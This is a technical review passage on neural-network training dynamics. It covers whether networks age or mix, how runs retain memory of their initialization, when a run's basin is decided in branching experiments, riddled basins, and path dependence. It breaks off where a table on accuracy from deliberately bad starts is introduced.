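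They trained each network with SGD to bring it into a basin, then switched to Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature. After a waiting time, they measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move by more than a small distance ε. In over-parameterized networks, this time was inversely proportional to the temperature, as it would be for freely diffusing weights. It did not depend on the waiting time, so these networks did not age. They almost stopped moving when the noise was switched off. Under-parameterized networks did age at low temperatures, and so did networks trained with a penalty on large weights. But the researchers did not see the plateau typical of glasses in any phase, or relaxation times that diverge at a temperature above zero.

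Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, did find ageing in an over-parameterized network. They used SGD to train recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in, to predict the next chord in Bach chorales. The networks in the two-time test had two hidden layers of 30, 68 or 90 neurons each, where 68 is close to the smallest width that can fit the data. They saved the weights at five ages, up to 3.2 million steps, and then continued training for at least three times as long.

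In the narrowest network, displacement depended on t/t_w, as it does in a class of spin glasses. In the widest, the same rule held approximately at younger ages but broke down at the two greatest ages, around when the loss made its final approach to its lowest value. Fading noise can't explain this ageing. Hertz and Tyrcha corrected each increment of displacement for the noise at that time, rather than dividing by the noise at one moment. This correction would completely remove the illusion in the invented example. The noise in their networks also mostly grew during training before levelling off.

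Much of the disagreement comes from when each team started measuring. Kerr Winter and Janssen began after SGD had brought their networks into a basin, which for over-parameterized networks is a flat region with near-zero loss. The other two teams also measured during the descent, and both saw over-parameterized networks age until the loss approached its floor. The three studies therefore agree about the late stage, even though they used different networks and noise.

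The choice of noise makes the results hard to compare in detail. Kerr Winter and Janssen avoided SGD for these measurements because its noise is correlated and varies over time. But Langevin noise can push a network along flat directions in which SGD would provide no noise. Their result therefore shows that the flat region doesn't slow down a network driven by Langevin noise, but not how far SGD would move through that region.

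They also couldn't vary the waiting time by as much as a factor of ten, while Hertz and Tyrcha varied it by a factor of 16 but used single runs. Both groups could easily have missed a weak dependence on age. The length of the second interval, t, also matters because even an ageing glass looks stationary when t is much shorter than the waiting time, t_w. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) uses this idea in a theory of wide quadratic networks, assuming that the motion has a fast part that looks stationary and a slow part that ages.

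The measured growth of displacement over a run also depends on the time scale. In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Chen, Qu and Gong found that the weights spread faster than in ordinary diffusion at first and more slowly later, and that the slow spreading continued in a run of 5,000 passes over the data. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) fitted a power law to the continuing motion of a pretrained ResNet-18 and found that the exponent was larger when the fit covered a longer stretch, so a single exponent is probably more a property of the stretch measured than of the network.

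Studies disagree about whether penalizing large weights leads to ageing. Kerr Winter and Janssen found ageing when they added such a penalty, because it removes the flat regions, whereas Baity-Jesi and colleagues noticed no significant difference when they added explicit regularization. This matters in practice because developers often use weight decay, which for plain SGD has the same effect as such a penalty. The two teams may have used penalties of very different strength, but neither result settles how a large network with ordinary weight decay behaves. The over-parameterized phase may also have traps, since some of Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks failed to reach a loss near zero there, and success depended strongly on the starting weights.

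### Transformers

Nobody seems to have published a full two-time test on a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The closest measurement comes from *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), which tracked Pythia, a family of open language models, from training step 120,000 to 130,000. The squared distance between the weights and their earlier values kept growing as a power of time. The log-probabilities the models assigned to texts spread much more slowly and stayed in a fairly narrow region.

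A language model's behaviour may settle while its weights are still changing, and weight displacement alone would then exaggerate how far the model is from a steady state. But because this measurement uses only one starting time, it can't distinguish ageing from stationary diffusion. A summary over many texts can also miss a change that affects only a few.

Small transformers sometimes change their behaviour dramatically long after the training loss has become low, which researchers call grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, using a fifth of the cases as training data. Across five seeds, the network got nearly all its training examples right by about step 200 but only began to answer new cases correctly around step 14,260 on average. Anyone who stopped at step 1,000 because the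 training accuracy had levelled off would have kept a different kind of solution from the one the network reached later.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the network wanders at random through the set of weights with zero loss until it finds a roomy valley, where the general solution probably lies. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), a related proposal treats grokking as the relaxation of a glass. In this account, weak gradients make the weights move slowly, so typical runs stay for a long time among solutions that take up little volume, even though larger regions are accessible and statistically favoured. If this is right, training does eventually reach the larger regions, as a counting argument requires, but only in runs that last long enough.

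However, the grokking experiment is weak evidence for such a random walk because it used strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards smaller values after the network has fitted its examples. Weight decay can move a network to a general solution without equilibration, and the solution it reaches depends on the weight decay as well as on volume.

### What steady diffusion shows about mixing

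If a large network reaches the late regime of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, where the loss is near zero and the noise-corrected displacement depends only on t, then little obstructs its movement over the distances measured. This counts against the idea that each training run gets stuck in a narrow minimum.

The absence of barriers doesn't mean that the run explores the whole region. In ordinary diffusion, the typical distance travelled grows as the square root of time, so covering a hundred times the distance takes ten thousand times as long. If a typical weight moves by 0.01 in 10⁵ steps, it needs about 10⁹ steps to move by 1. Fading noise slows the movement further, and a run whose noise disappears may stop before it has gone far.

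Kurchan (2026), in *After thermalization*, shows that ordinary quantities in a large physical system settle long before the system has explored its states in detail, even if the system is ergodic. If the system forgets its state after a time τ, then by time t it has drawn only about t/τ independent samples, and it has probably missed any region whose probability is much below τ/t. With a forgetting time of 1,000 steps, a run of 10⁵ steps gives about 100 independent samples, so it could easily miss a region that holds 0.5% of the equilibrium probability. The omission would hardly affect mean squared displacement, which is an average over all the weights.

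The two-time test also follows one run at a time, whereas mixing means that runs with different starts end up with the same distribution. In the small MNIST experiment by Li, Wang and Wang, two groups of runs stayed apart, but a displacement curve from any single run would probably have looked stationary by the end.

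## Can a run remember its start when nothing blocks its way?

Barriers may explain why the two groups of runs in Li, Wang and Wang's MNIST experiment never merged. But a run can also keep a permanent trace of its starting weights on a landscape without barriers. A linear model with two weights shows how.

### Two weights and one example

The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, so the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 2) times the vector (1, 1), so every step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum w₁ + w₂ moves to 2, while the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value.

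Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). The weights at the start (2, −2) also sum to zero, but they differ by 4, so a run from there ends at (3, −1). Both runs fit the example perfectly, yet for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 3. The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between the two end points, so the gradient there is also zero and neither run moves toward the other.

The noise in SGD doesn't push them along it either. In a linear model, the gradient on one example is the prediction error times the input, so every step lies in the span of the data, the set of directions we can build by adding multiples of the training inputs. Here the span is the direction (1, 1), and the two end points differ in the perpendicular direction (1, −1). The learning rate, batch size, data order and even label errors affect only how the run moves within the span.

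Langevin noise would erase the difference, but there would be no equilibrium measure because the line of perfect fits is infinitely long. Under SGD, any distribution of runs along the line is stationary, so there are infinitely many stationary measures, and the initialization distribution determines which one the runs reach. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s, the predictions for (1, 0) over many seeds have mean 1 and variance s/2, however long the runs last.

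### Directions the data barely touch

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the linear model for any number of weights. They split the weight space into independent directions, each with a number κ that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. The influence of the starting weights along a direction shrinks as exp(−κt), where t is time in units set by the learning rate. It never shrinks along directions where κ is zero, which they call the frozen subspace. This subspace always exists when the weights outnumber the examples. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) also describes a frozen subspace in deep linear networks.

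A finite run also retains some of its starting point along directions in which κ is small but positive. Suppose we add a second example to the two-weight model, with the input (0.01, −0.01) and the target 0. Only the weights (1, 1) now fit both examples, so the data determine the right answer for (1, 0), which is 1. But at a learning rate of 0.1, the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks by only 0.002 per cent per step. The run from (2, −2) predicts about 2.96 for (1, 0) after 1,000 steps, and still 1.27 after 100,000. Its loss falls from 2 to about 0.0008 within the first hundred steps, so the training curve would give little sign that there was more to learn.

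A large language model trained on more examples than it has weights may therefore have no frozen directions, yet its final weights may still depend on its initial ones. This happens when κ is large enough relative to the length of the run.

### Li and Goldenfeld's transition

Li and Goldenfeld study this kind of memory in linear regression with d weights and N examples, letting both grow while a = d/N stays fixed. A "teacher" model with random weights labels random inputs and adds noise of variance D. A "student" of the same form learns from these labels by SGD. They solve the dynamics with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the d interacting weights with a single typical weight. The random forces on that weight must have statistics that agree with its own behaviour.

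The main quantity is the response, the fraction of a small push to a weight that remains after a time τ. When a is below 1, the push eventually dies out. When a is above 1, the response levels off at (a − 1)/a. Li and Goldenfeld compare this to a superconductor, in which a current continues without a voltage. Counting directions gives the same number, because the examples span N of the d directions and a fraction 1 − N/d of a random push therefore lies in directions that training never changes. In the two-weight model a is 2, so raising w₁ by 1 and training again leaves it ½ higher than before.

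They also show that the run violates the fluctuation–dissipation relation, a standard test for equilibrium. Let C(τ) be the correlation between a weight's fluctuations at two moments τ apart, and R(τ) the response. At equilibrium,

R(τ) = −(1/T) dC/dτ

so a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it reacts to a push. If R levels off at a positive value, C would have to fall at a constant rate for ever. That is impossible, because a stationary correlation can never be larger in size than C(0). The relation therefore fails for every a above 1. Below 1, Li and Goldenfeld find that it holds, but with an effective temperature that, unlike an ordinary one, depends on the variance of the starting weights.

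For a above 1, the average squared error on new examples after long training is

error = (s + r)(a − 1)/a + D a/(a − 1)

Here s is the variance of the starting weights and r is the mean square of the teacher's weights. The first term comes from the frozen directions, where the student keeps its random starting weights and learns nothing about the teacher's. The second term comes from label noise. Li and Goldenfeld checked the formula in simulations with 1,000 examples and r = D = 1, averaging ten runs of about 100,000 steps for each value of a. The errors closely matched the formula. The randomness of the batches slowed training but didn't change the final error.

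### Does the memory improve generalization?

Li and Goldenfeld conclude that broken ergodicity explains why over-parameterized networks generalize well. In their view, a run confined to a subspace around its starting weights can't fit as much of the noise. Their formula doesn't support the part of this claim about memory. The table gives the errors the formula predicts for r = 1, D = 0.1 and fairly clean labels.

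| Weights per example, a | Lasting response | Error with s = 0 | Error with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.91 |

As a rises above 1, the error first falls, which is the improvement they want to explain, but then it rises again while the lasting response keeps growing. (In this model the teacher grows with the student, so raising a also reduces the number of examples per unknown weight.) Random starting weights increase the error in every row. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 1.1, which is lower than most of the entries with s = 1. In the simulated case, with r = D = 1, the formula never gives an error below 2, which is the error a model would get by always answering zero.

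We can separate confinement from memory by adding a very small amount of weight decay. Li and Goldenfeld's formula for training with weight decay has no term for the starting weights. As the decay becomes weaker, the formula's predicted error approaches that of the formula above with s = 0. So for every a above 1, a run that eventually stops depending on its random starting weights generalizes better than one that continues to depend on them. *Minnorm training* (2018) found the same in a linear network. Its method shrinks the weights in the frozen directions, which removed the test error's dependence on the scale of the starting weights.

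Advani and Saxe have a more convincing explanation of the improvement just above a = 1. Label noise does the most harm in directions where κ is tiny but not zero, because fitting the noise there requires large changes in the weights. There are many such directions when the numbers of weights and examples are nearly equal. With more weights, a gap opens between the frozen directions and the rest, so the harmful ones disappear. Confinement helps in this account because a frozen direction can't fit noise, but good generalization also requires small starting weights. Nonlinear networks show a similar pattern. According to *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), increasing the scale of the starting weights can make a network behave like a linear model around its start, and in practice it then generalizes less well.

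### Weight decay and real optimizers

Weight decay shrinks the weights in every direction, including the frozen ones. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁴, the difference between the two runs in the first example falls to 90 per cent of its initial size after 1,000 steps, 37 per cent after 10,000 and 0.005 per cent after 100,000. Their predictions for (1, 0), which would otherwise always differ by 2, then differ by 1.8, 0.74 and 0.0001 respectively. The same protocol can therefore preserve almost all of the initial difference or almost none, depending on when the developer stops training. The difference decays on a time scale of 1/(ηλ) steps, the same as in the Fast Equilibrium conjecture.

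When the learning rate changes during the run, the amount of forgetting depends on the sum of ηλ over all the steps. With a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, about 5 per cent of a difference in a frozen direction would survive 100,000 steps. If the learning rate instead fell linearly from that value to zero, 22 per cent would survive.

Developers of large models mostly use variants of Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. Its steps can leave the span of the data, but the final weights still depend on the starting weights. If one run starts at (1, 1) and another at (3, −1), both fit the example perfectly, so the gradient is zero and neither run moves. The same holds for any optimizer that changes the weights only in response to gradients. Removing this dependence requires something else, such as weight decay or added noise.

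Weight decay guarantees that a linear regression run forgets its start, because it leaves the loss with a single minimum, but there is no such guarantee for networks whose loss has several basins. Adding mild weight decay to the toy landscape L(w) = (w² − 1)² moves its two minima slightly closer together, but each run still stays on the side where it started. Weight decay can therefore erase a run's starting position within a basin without changing which basin the run is in.

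### Valleys that come from symmetry

Networks with more than one layer have valleys of another kind. Take a model that predicts uwx for the input x. Doubling u and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best fits form a curve on which the product uw is constant. If g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to uw, one step of SGD changes u to u − ηgw and w to w − ηgu. Multiplying out gives

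(new u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²)(old u² − w²)

Without noise and with very small steps, the first factor stays so close to 1 that u² − w² is practically constant. The later weights therefore still reflect how unequal the two were at the start. With noisy batches, g keeps fluctuating around zero and u² − w² decays until the weights are equal in size. *Law of Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves a general version of this result and notes that the same symmetry occurs in ReLU networks and in the attention layers of transformers.

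They describe the result as a loss of ergodicity, because SGD doesn't visit all solutions with the same loss equally often, so the Gibbs rule that equal loss means equal probability density fails. This is almost the reverse of what happens in Li and Goldenfeld's model, where runs with different starts stay apart. Here, noise brings them together on a small part of the valley. Once the model fits every example exactly, though, g is zero on every batch and any remaining imbalance stays.

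Ziyin and colleagues then add up many such products to form a diagonal linear network, in which each product is a subnetwork. When the products have two weights, the ratio between the outputs of any two active subnetworks never changes. When they have three or more, all the active subnetworks become equally strong. In both cases, the number of subnetworks that stay active depends on the starting weights. The long-run distribution of the network's total output depends on this number only when the products have three or more weights. With two, the weights retain information about the start that has no effect on the network's behaviour. The model has only one input variable, but it shows that depth can determine whether information about the start retained in the weights affects what the network computes.

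### Stochastic collapse

Symmetry also creates sets of weights that SGD can enter but not leave. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of weights invariant if a run that starts in it stays there, regardless of the batches and learning rate. For example, two identical neurons in the same layer receive identical gradients, so they remain identical even if the network would do better with two different ones. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero also stays that way if its activation function maps zero to zero. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs that could become identical.

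A random start has probability zero of lying exactly in such a set, so these sets matter only if training moves towards them. Noise can push a run towards a set even where the loss decreases away from it. Suppose that each step multiplies a run's distance from the set by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average distance then grows by 5 per cent per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical run is at 0.5 per cent of its original distance. The average grows because of a few runs that happen to get unusually many 1.5s. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove for one dimension that a run close to such a point converges to it if and only if the average logarithm of this factor is negative. A point that repels runs at a low learning rate can therefore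 attract them at a higher one.

Chen and colleagues analyze a landscape much like the toy one, L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)², but with noise of strength ζ|w| instead of constant strength. The noise disappears at w = 0, the top of the hump, so in their continuous approximation no run crosses it. At low noise, a run that starts on the right stays there. Once ζ exceeds √2, runs from both sides collapse onto the top of the hump, a local maximum of the loss, so where they end no longer depends on where they started.

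The team trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, to look for collapse in real networks. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, though the team counted two neurons as the same if they differed by up to about 10 per cent. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Batch size had less regular effects, which fits poorly with a theory in which the noise depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

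How closely a run approached an invariant set can affect it long after the set has stopped attracting it. When the learning rate drops, the set may begin to repel the run, but a run that has come closer takes longer to escape. If the distance grows exponentially, a run that starts a millionth of a unit away needs twice as long to reach a distance of 1 as a run that starts a thousandth away. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the learning rate high for different lengths of time before lowering it. The training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, yet networks that stayed at the high rate for longer had fewer independent neurons and reached higher accuracy after the drop. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the extra training could have improved the networks in other ways.

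## When is the end point of a run decided, and what can change it?

The starting weights and the random batches both affect where a run ends, but their influence varies during training. Researchers can find when the outcome becomes fixed by copying a partly trained network, training the copies separately and comparing the results.

### The branching experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the method. They train a parent network for t steps and copy it. The two copies begin with identical weights, but each then sees the training images in its own random order, with its own random distortions. When both have finished training, the team moves along the straight line between their final weights, w_A and w_B:

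w(α) = (1 − α) w_A + α w_B, with α running from 0 to 1

The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its two ends. If it is close to zero, the copies lie in the same linearly connected region of low loss, and the noise after step t made no difference to which region the run reached. Repeating the experiment for many values of t shows when this choice becomes final. (Frankle and colleagues actually measured classification error instead of loss, and counted a rise of less than 2 per cent as no barrier.)

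The toy landscape L(w) = (w² − 1)² shows how early that can happen. From a position w, the chance of reaching the right-hand well first is the integral of exp(L/T) from −1 to w, divided by the same integral from −1 to 1. At a temperature of T = 0.05, two copies of a parent at the top of the hump (w = 0) end up in different wells half the time. This falls to 31 per cent if the parent has moved to w = 0.1 before being copied, 8 per cent at 0.2 and 1 per cent at 0.3. At w = 0.3 the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.83, so the outcome is almost always decided before most of the descent has happened.

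The end point of a run is also decided early in real image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues found that their smallest network, LeNet on MNIST, was stable even when they copied it before the first step. Every larger network was unstable at that point, and somewhere along the line between the copies the error rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, or 3 per cent of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Inception-v3 took 16 per cent of training and ResNet-50 took 20 per cent. These figures are based on error on new images. When the team measured error on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was unstable at every branching point they tried.

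Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which alone could shrink the barrier. To test this, the team trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length schedule regardless of when they branched. The results were indistinguishable from the original results.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in more detail in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They kept the learning rate constant for 200 passes over the data, so a falling learning rate can't explain the results. The barrier between copies of ResNet-20 disappeared when they made the copies after two or three passes, about 1 to 1.5 per cent of the run. Making the copies even later made the final networks' predictions more alike, although the barrier was already gone. The region where a run ends is therefore settled first, and noise continues to affect where in that region it ends.

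They also tracked how training on one input affects the output for another. If J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs for input x with respect to all the weights, the neural tangent kernel is

κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

A small gradient step on x′ changes the network's output for x in proportion to the kernel κ(x, x′). The kernel changed rapidly until the barrier disappeared, then slowly and at a steady speed. To measure what the kernel had learned at different times, the team trained a network normally up to each time and then replaced it with its linear approximation for the rest of training. Switching after three or four passes through the training data gave at most a third of the error from switching at initialization, but only switching after 30 to 90 passes matched ordinary training. A network thus settles on a region well before it has finished learning the features it will use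 in that region.

### What a barrier means

Two networks can be in the same basin even when there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Suppose the model that predicts uwx is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(uw − 1)². The weights (u, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) compute the same function and fit the example perfectly, and the curve uw = 1 connects them at zero loss. But the loss is about 0.16 at (1.25, 1.25), the midpoint of the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues expect that curved paths of constant error connect all the networks they studied. Their test therefore measures when a run's linearly connected region is determined, and that region may be only part of a basin.

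The experiment is still good evidence about mixing. If runs moved freely between these regions after step t, copies made at step t would often finish in different regions, with barriers between them. For ResNet-20, copies made at any point after the first 3 per cent of training reliably finished in the same region. So runs don't spread over the regions in the time that remains, whatever connects them. If we count each linearly connected region as a component, Palmer's occurrence probabilities are practically fixed by then.

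The choice of region also matters for pruning and model merging. A common way to prune a network is to train it, remove its smallest weights, reset the others to their values at an early step k and train again. Frankle and colleagues found that with k = 0, heavily pruned versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks. The pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to noise, which for the larger ones required resetting to a step early in training instead of to initialization. Model merging combines several trained networks into one, sometimes by averaging their weights. The average of two networks is the midpoint of the line between them, so the merged network performs poorly if there is a high barrier at that point. *Model Merging* (2026) still uses the branching test to explain when networks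 share a region.

### The butterfly effect

In these experiments, the copies get different noise at every step after branching, so a barrier between them could come from the accumulated noise or from the sensitivity of training itself. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by copying a network at step t, making one small change to the weights of one copy, and training both on identical batches with identical distortions and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two copies ended with exactly the same weights.

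Their main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, usually for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their size was enough to produce a large barrier. The team then changed fewer and fewer weights, and a barrier still appeared when only one differed. That change was much smaller than the differences that arise when hardware adds numbers in varying order. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same outcome unless the arithmetic is also deterministic.

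This extreme sensitivity fades early, and the same changes made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, or about 125 steps in, led to much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only a change as large as 10 per cent of the initial weights had any effect on the barrier. The drop comes earlier than the 3 per cent mark that Frankle and colleagues found for the same kind of network, as expected, because one small change disturbs a run less than fresh noise at every later step. Kwok and colleagues checked that the barriers from a single change are a lower bound on those from continuing noise.

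The copies seem to have reached different solutions, although a barrier alone doesn't show how differently they behave. Barriers could also arise if the copies had learned the same function with their hidden neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together, but it did not lower the barriers at all. The search is approximate, so a better one might succeed. But other researchers have used the same algorithm to lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so its failure here is evidence against reordering as the explanation.

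The team found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, and that both grew in nearly the same way for small and large initial changes. This doesn't quite match the chaos suggested by the comparison with a butterfly, in which small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. It is unclear what drives the growth.

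Developers can make training less sensitive to small changes at the start, but so far they haven't eliminated the sensitivity. Shallower and wider networks, larger batches and slower learning-rate warmup all reduced it, while Adam and weight decay increased it. Even with a wide network and slow warmup, a small change at the start still made runs diverge from each other.

### Pretrained networks

Most language models are pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that are far from random. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. In their image classifiers, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, though this depended on the tasks. A network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable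 than one trained in the reverse order.

Language models didn't follow this pattern. The team fine-tuned BERT, an older text model, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, which test whether one text supports or answers another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, an open language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems produced a similar reversal. The team suspects that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. The evidence is thin, with only two runs per setting, but it is enough to reject a simple rule that every stage of training makes the outcome more settled.

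### Riddled basins

If changing one weight can redirect a run, a developer might hope to make the outcome predictable by fixing the starting weights more precisely. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue in a paper they have since revised that this often doesn't work. They train pairs of networks whose starting weights differ by at most ε and record the fraction f(ε) of pairs that end up at different destinations. For small ε, this fraction often follows a power law,

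f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. In the toy landscape without noise, a single point at w = 0 separates the two basins. Two nearby starts end up differently only if this point lies between them, so halving ε halves f and φ is 1. If φ is 0.08, halving f requires dividing ε by 2^12.5, or almost 6,000. If φ is zero, greater precision doesn't help at all.

An exponent near zero is typical of riddled basins. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it contains a positive volume of points that lead elsewhere, so an arbitrarily small change to any starting point in the basin can change where the run ends. An ordinary boundary between basins has no volume, so almost every starting point is some distance from it and a small enough change leaves the run in the same basin.

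Ly and Gong first show how this can happen in a network with four weights, which connect one input, two hidden neurons and one output. They train it on eight random examples by gradient descent without noise. Like the networks in the work on stochastic collapse, it has invariant sets. Two of these matter here, one where the hidden neurons are identical and one where they are exact opposites. Each is a plane in the four-dimensional weight space.

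At a learning rate of 2.7, a run in the plane of identical neurons never settles but moves chaotically within a bounded region. A run just outside the plane moves closer on some steps and further away on others. The logarithm of the factor by which its distance changes averages −0.019 per step, and because this is negative, the plane attracts a positive volume of starting points. Even so, the distance tended to grow in 29 per cent of 32-step stretches and in 0.7 per cent of 512-step stretches. Near certain exceptional points in the chaotic region, the plane repels runs. A run that approaches one of these points can be driven away towards the plane of opposite neurons, or its weights can grow without limit. Chaotic motion mixes the paths to these points so thoroughly that next to every start that leads to the plane of identical neurons, there are starts that lead elsewhere.

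Ly and Gong mapped more than four million starting points and found the destinations interwoven at every magnification they tried, with an uncertainty exponent of 0.080. The two planes' basins are also intermingled, meaning that each riddles the other.

### From four weights to deep networks

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks, including versions of VGG, ResNet and BERT, to look for the same signs at a larger scale. Their main example is a 12-layer version of VGG with only 12,036 weights, trained on MNIST. During training, some neurons in its last hidden layer shrink to almost nothing, and they define the run's destination as the set of neurons that disappear. One map of a two-dimensional slice of starting points contained 1,772 destinations. Near a chosen starting point, the uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 as ε varied over ten orders of magnitude. The result was the same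 with deterministic arithmetic. When they flipped only the last binary digit of a weight, pairs of the resulting networks still reached different destinations 47.7 per cent of the time.

The number of destinations overstates how varied the outcomes are, because networks that lose neuron 3 and networks that lose neuron 5 count as different even if renumbering the neurons would make them identical. The destinations near a single start are also less varied than those across the whole map. If two runs from the same small neighbourhood reach different destinations with probability 0.477, they reach the same one with probability 0.523. That probability is the sum of the squares of the destinations' shares, so one destination must receive at least 52 per cent of the runs. The result of any one run there is unpredictable, but the shares across many runs may be quite regular.

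Ly and Gong describe their results as consistent with riddling, but nobody has proved that the basins of these deep networks are riddled. A riddled basin has structure at every scale, and a computer can only test down to its rounding limit. In the four-weight model, they could check the known conditions for riddling one by one, but this isn't feasible in a deep network.

The featured case is also unusual because half of its training labels are deliberately wrong. Ly and Gong added the wrong labels to make the task harder and speed up the loss of neurons, so that it was practical to train enough networks. They report the same signs in networks trained on correct labels. They expect the map of destinations to change with longer training, even though accuracy had levelled off by the time they stopped.

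The learning rate matters more. At low learning rates, both the destinations and the predictions became reproducible, but the networks performed less well. In most of the configurations tested, the best-performing learning rate was within or close to the range where outcomes were irreproducible. A developer can therefore usually get predictable outcomes by giving up some performance. This also limits what riddling can explain, since riddling depends on the choice of learning rate and isn't a general property of networks.

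The two lines of research partly disagree about late training. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes soon stop creating a loss barrier. Ly and Gong expect sensitivity to decline but never vanish, because holes in a riddled basin exist arbitrarily close to its attractor. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. If a neuron survives in one copy of a network and disappears in the other, the copies end at different points, but the loss need not rise anywhere on the line between them.

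### Seed and protocol

Experiments that branch a run with fresh noise or slightly change its starting weights measure sensitivity to the seed. They vary only the randomness that depends on the seed and keep the architecture, data and learning rate the same. Sensitivity to the protocol is how much the distribution of outcomes changes when the developer alters the training procedure. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post, distinguishes variance across seeds from sensitivity to small changes in the set-up and to interventions early in training. It conjectures, without proof, that these tend to occur together.

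Even in the toy landscape, sensitivity to the seed and sensitivity to the protocol can occur separately. If we draw the starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, 99.9 per cent of noise-free runs end at +1. Moving the mean to −3 sends 99.9 per cent of them to −1, so the protocol determines almost every end point and the seed hardly matters. With a mean of 0, the seed determines where each run goes, and doubling the standard deviation leaves the split at 50 to 50.

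In a discussion of this distinction under the same forum post, one commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures show almost no path dependence, because training gives such replicable results. Another replied that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same attractor, a simple early intervention could still send the run somewhere else. Producing such a rare outcome takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and the second commenter argued that this is easy to supply.

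In a space with many dimensions, a starting point can be very improbable even when no single weight looks unusual. Suppose a million starting weights are each drawn independently from a normal distribution, then shifted by 1 per cent of their standard deviation, up or down according to a fixed pattern. Along the direction of the shift, the starting point has moved by ten standard deviations. A random draw would land that far out with a probability of about 10⁻²³, which corresponds to more than 75 bits. Most such shifts would probably have no interesting effect, but a few steps of training on a different objective move all the weights together in a direction that affects what the network computes.

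The second commenter gave the example of a small network with hidden layers 500 neurons wide. When it was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and then without the penalty, it learned a different boundary between the two classes than when it was trained without the penalty throughout. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The first commenter accepted that such interventions could redirect a run, but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes little difference to runs of the unaltered procedure. They agreed about the facts but used the term differently. Both senses matter when estimating the chance of a rare kind of model, because a thousand identical results from a thousand seeds are good evidence about the next run of that protocol, but weak evidence about a protocol with an extra stage.

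### Deliberately bad starts

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) give the clearest demonstration with real image classifiers in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They first made several copies of each image with some pixels blanked out, gave every copy its own random label, and trained a network until it had memorized all the labels, or as many as it could. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. Constructing this bad starting point requires no correct labels.

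Plain SGD fitted the correct labels perfectly from both a bad start and a random start, but the networks trained from the bad start did much worse on new images. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five seeds. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped images, and momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one.

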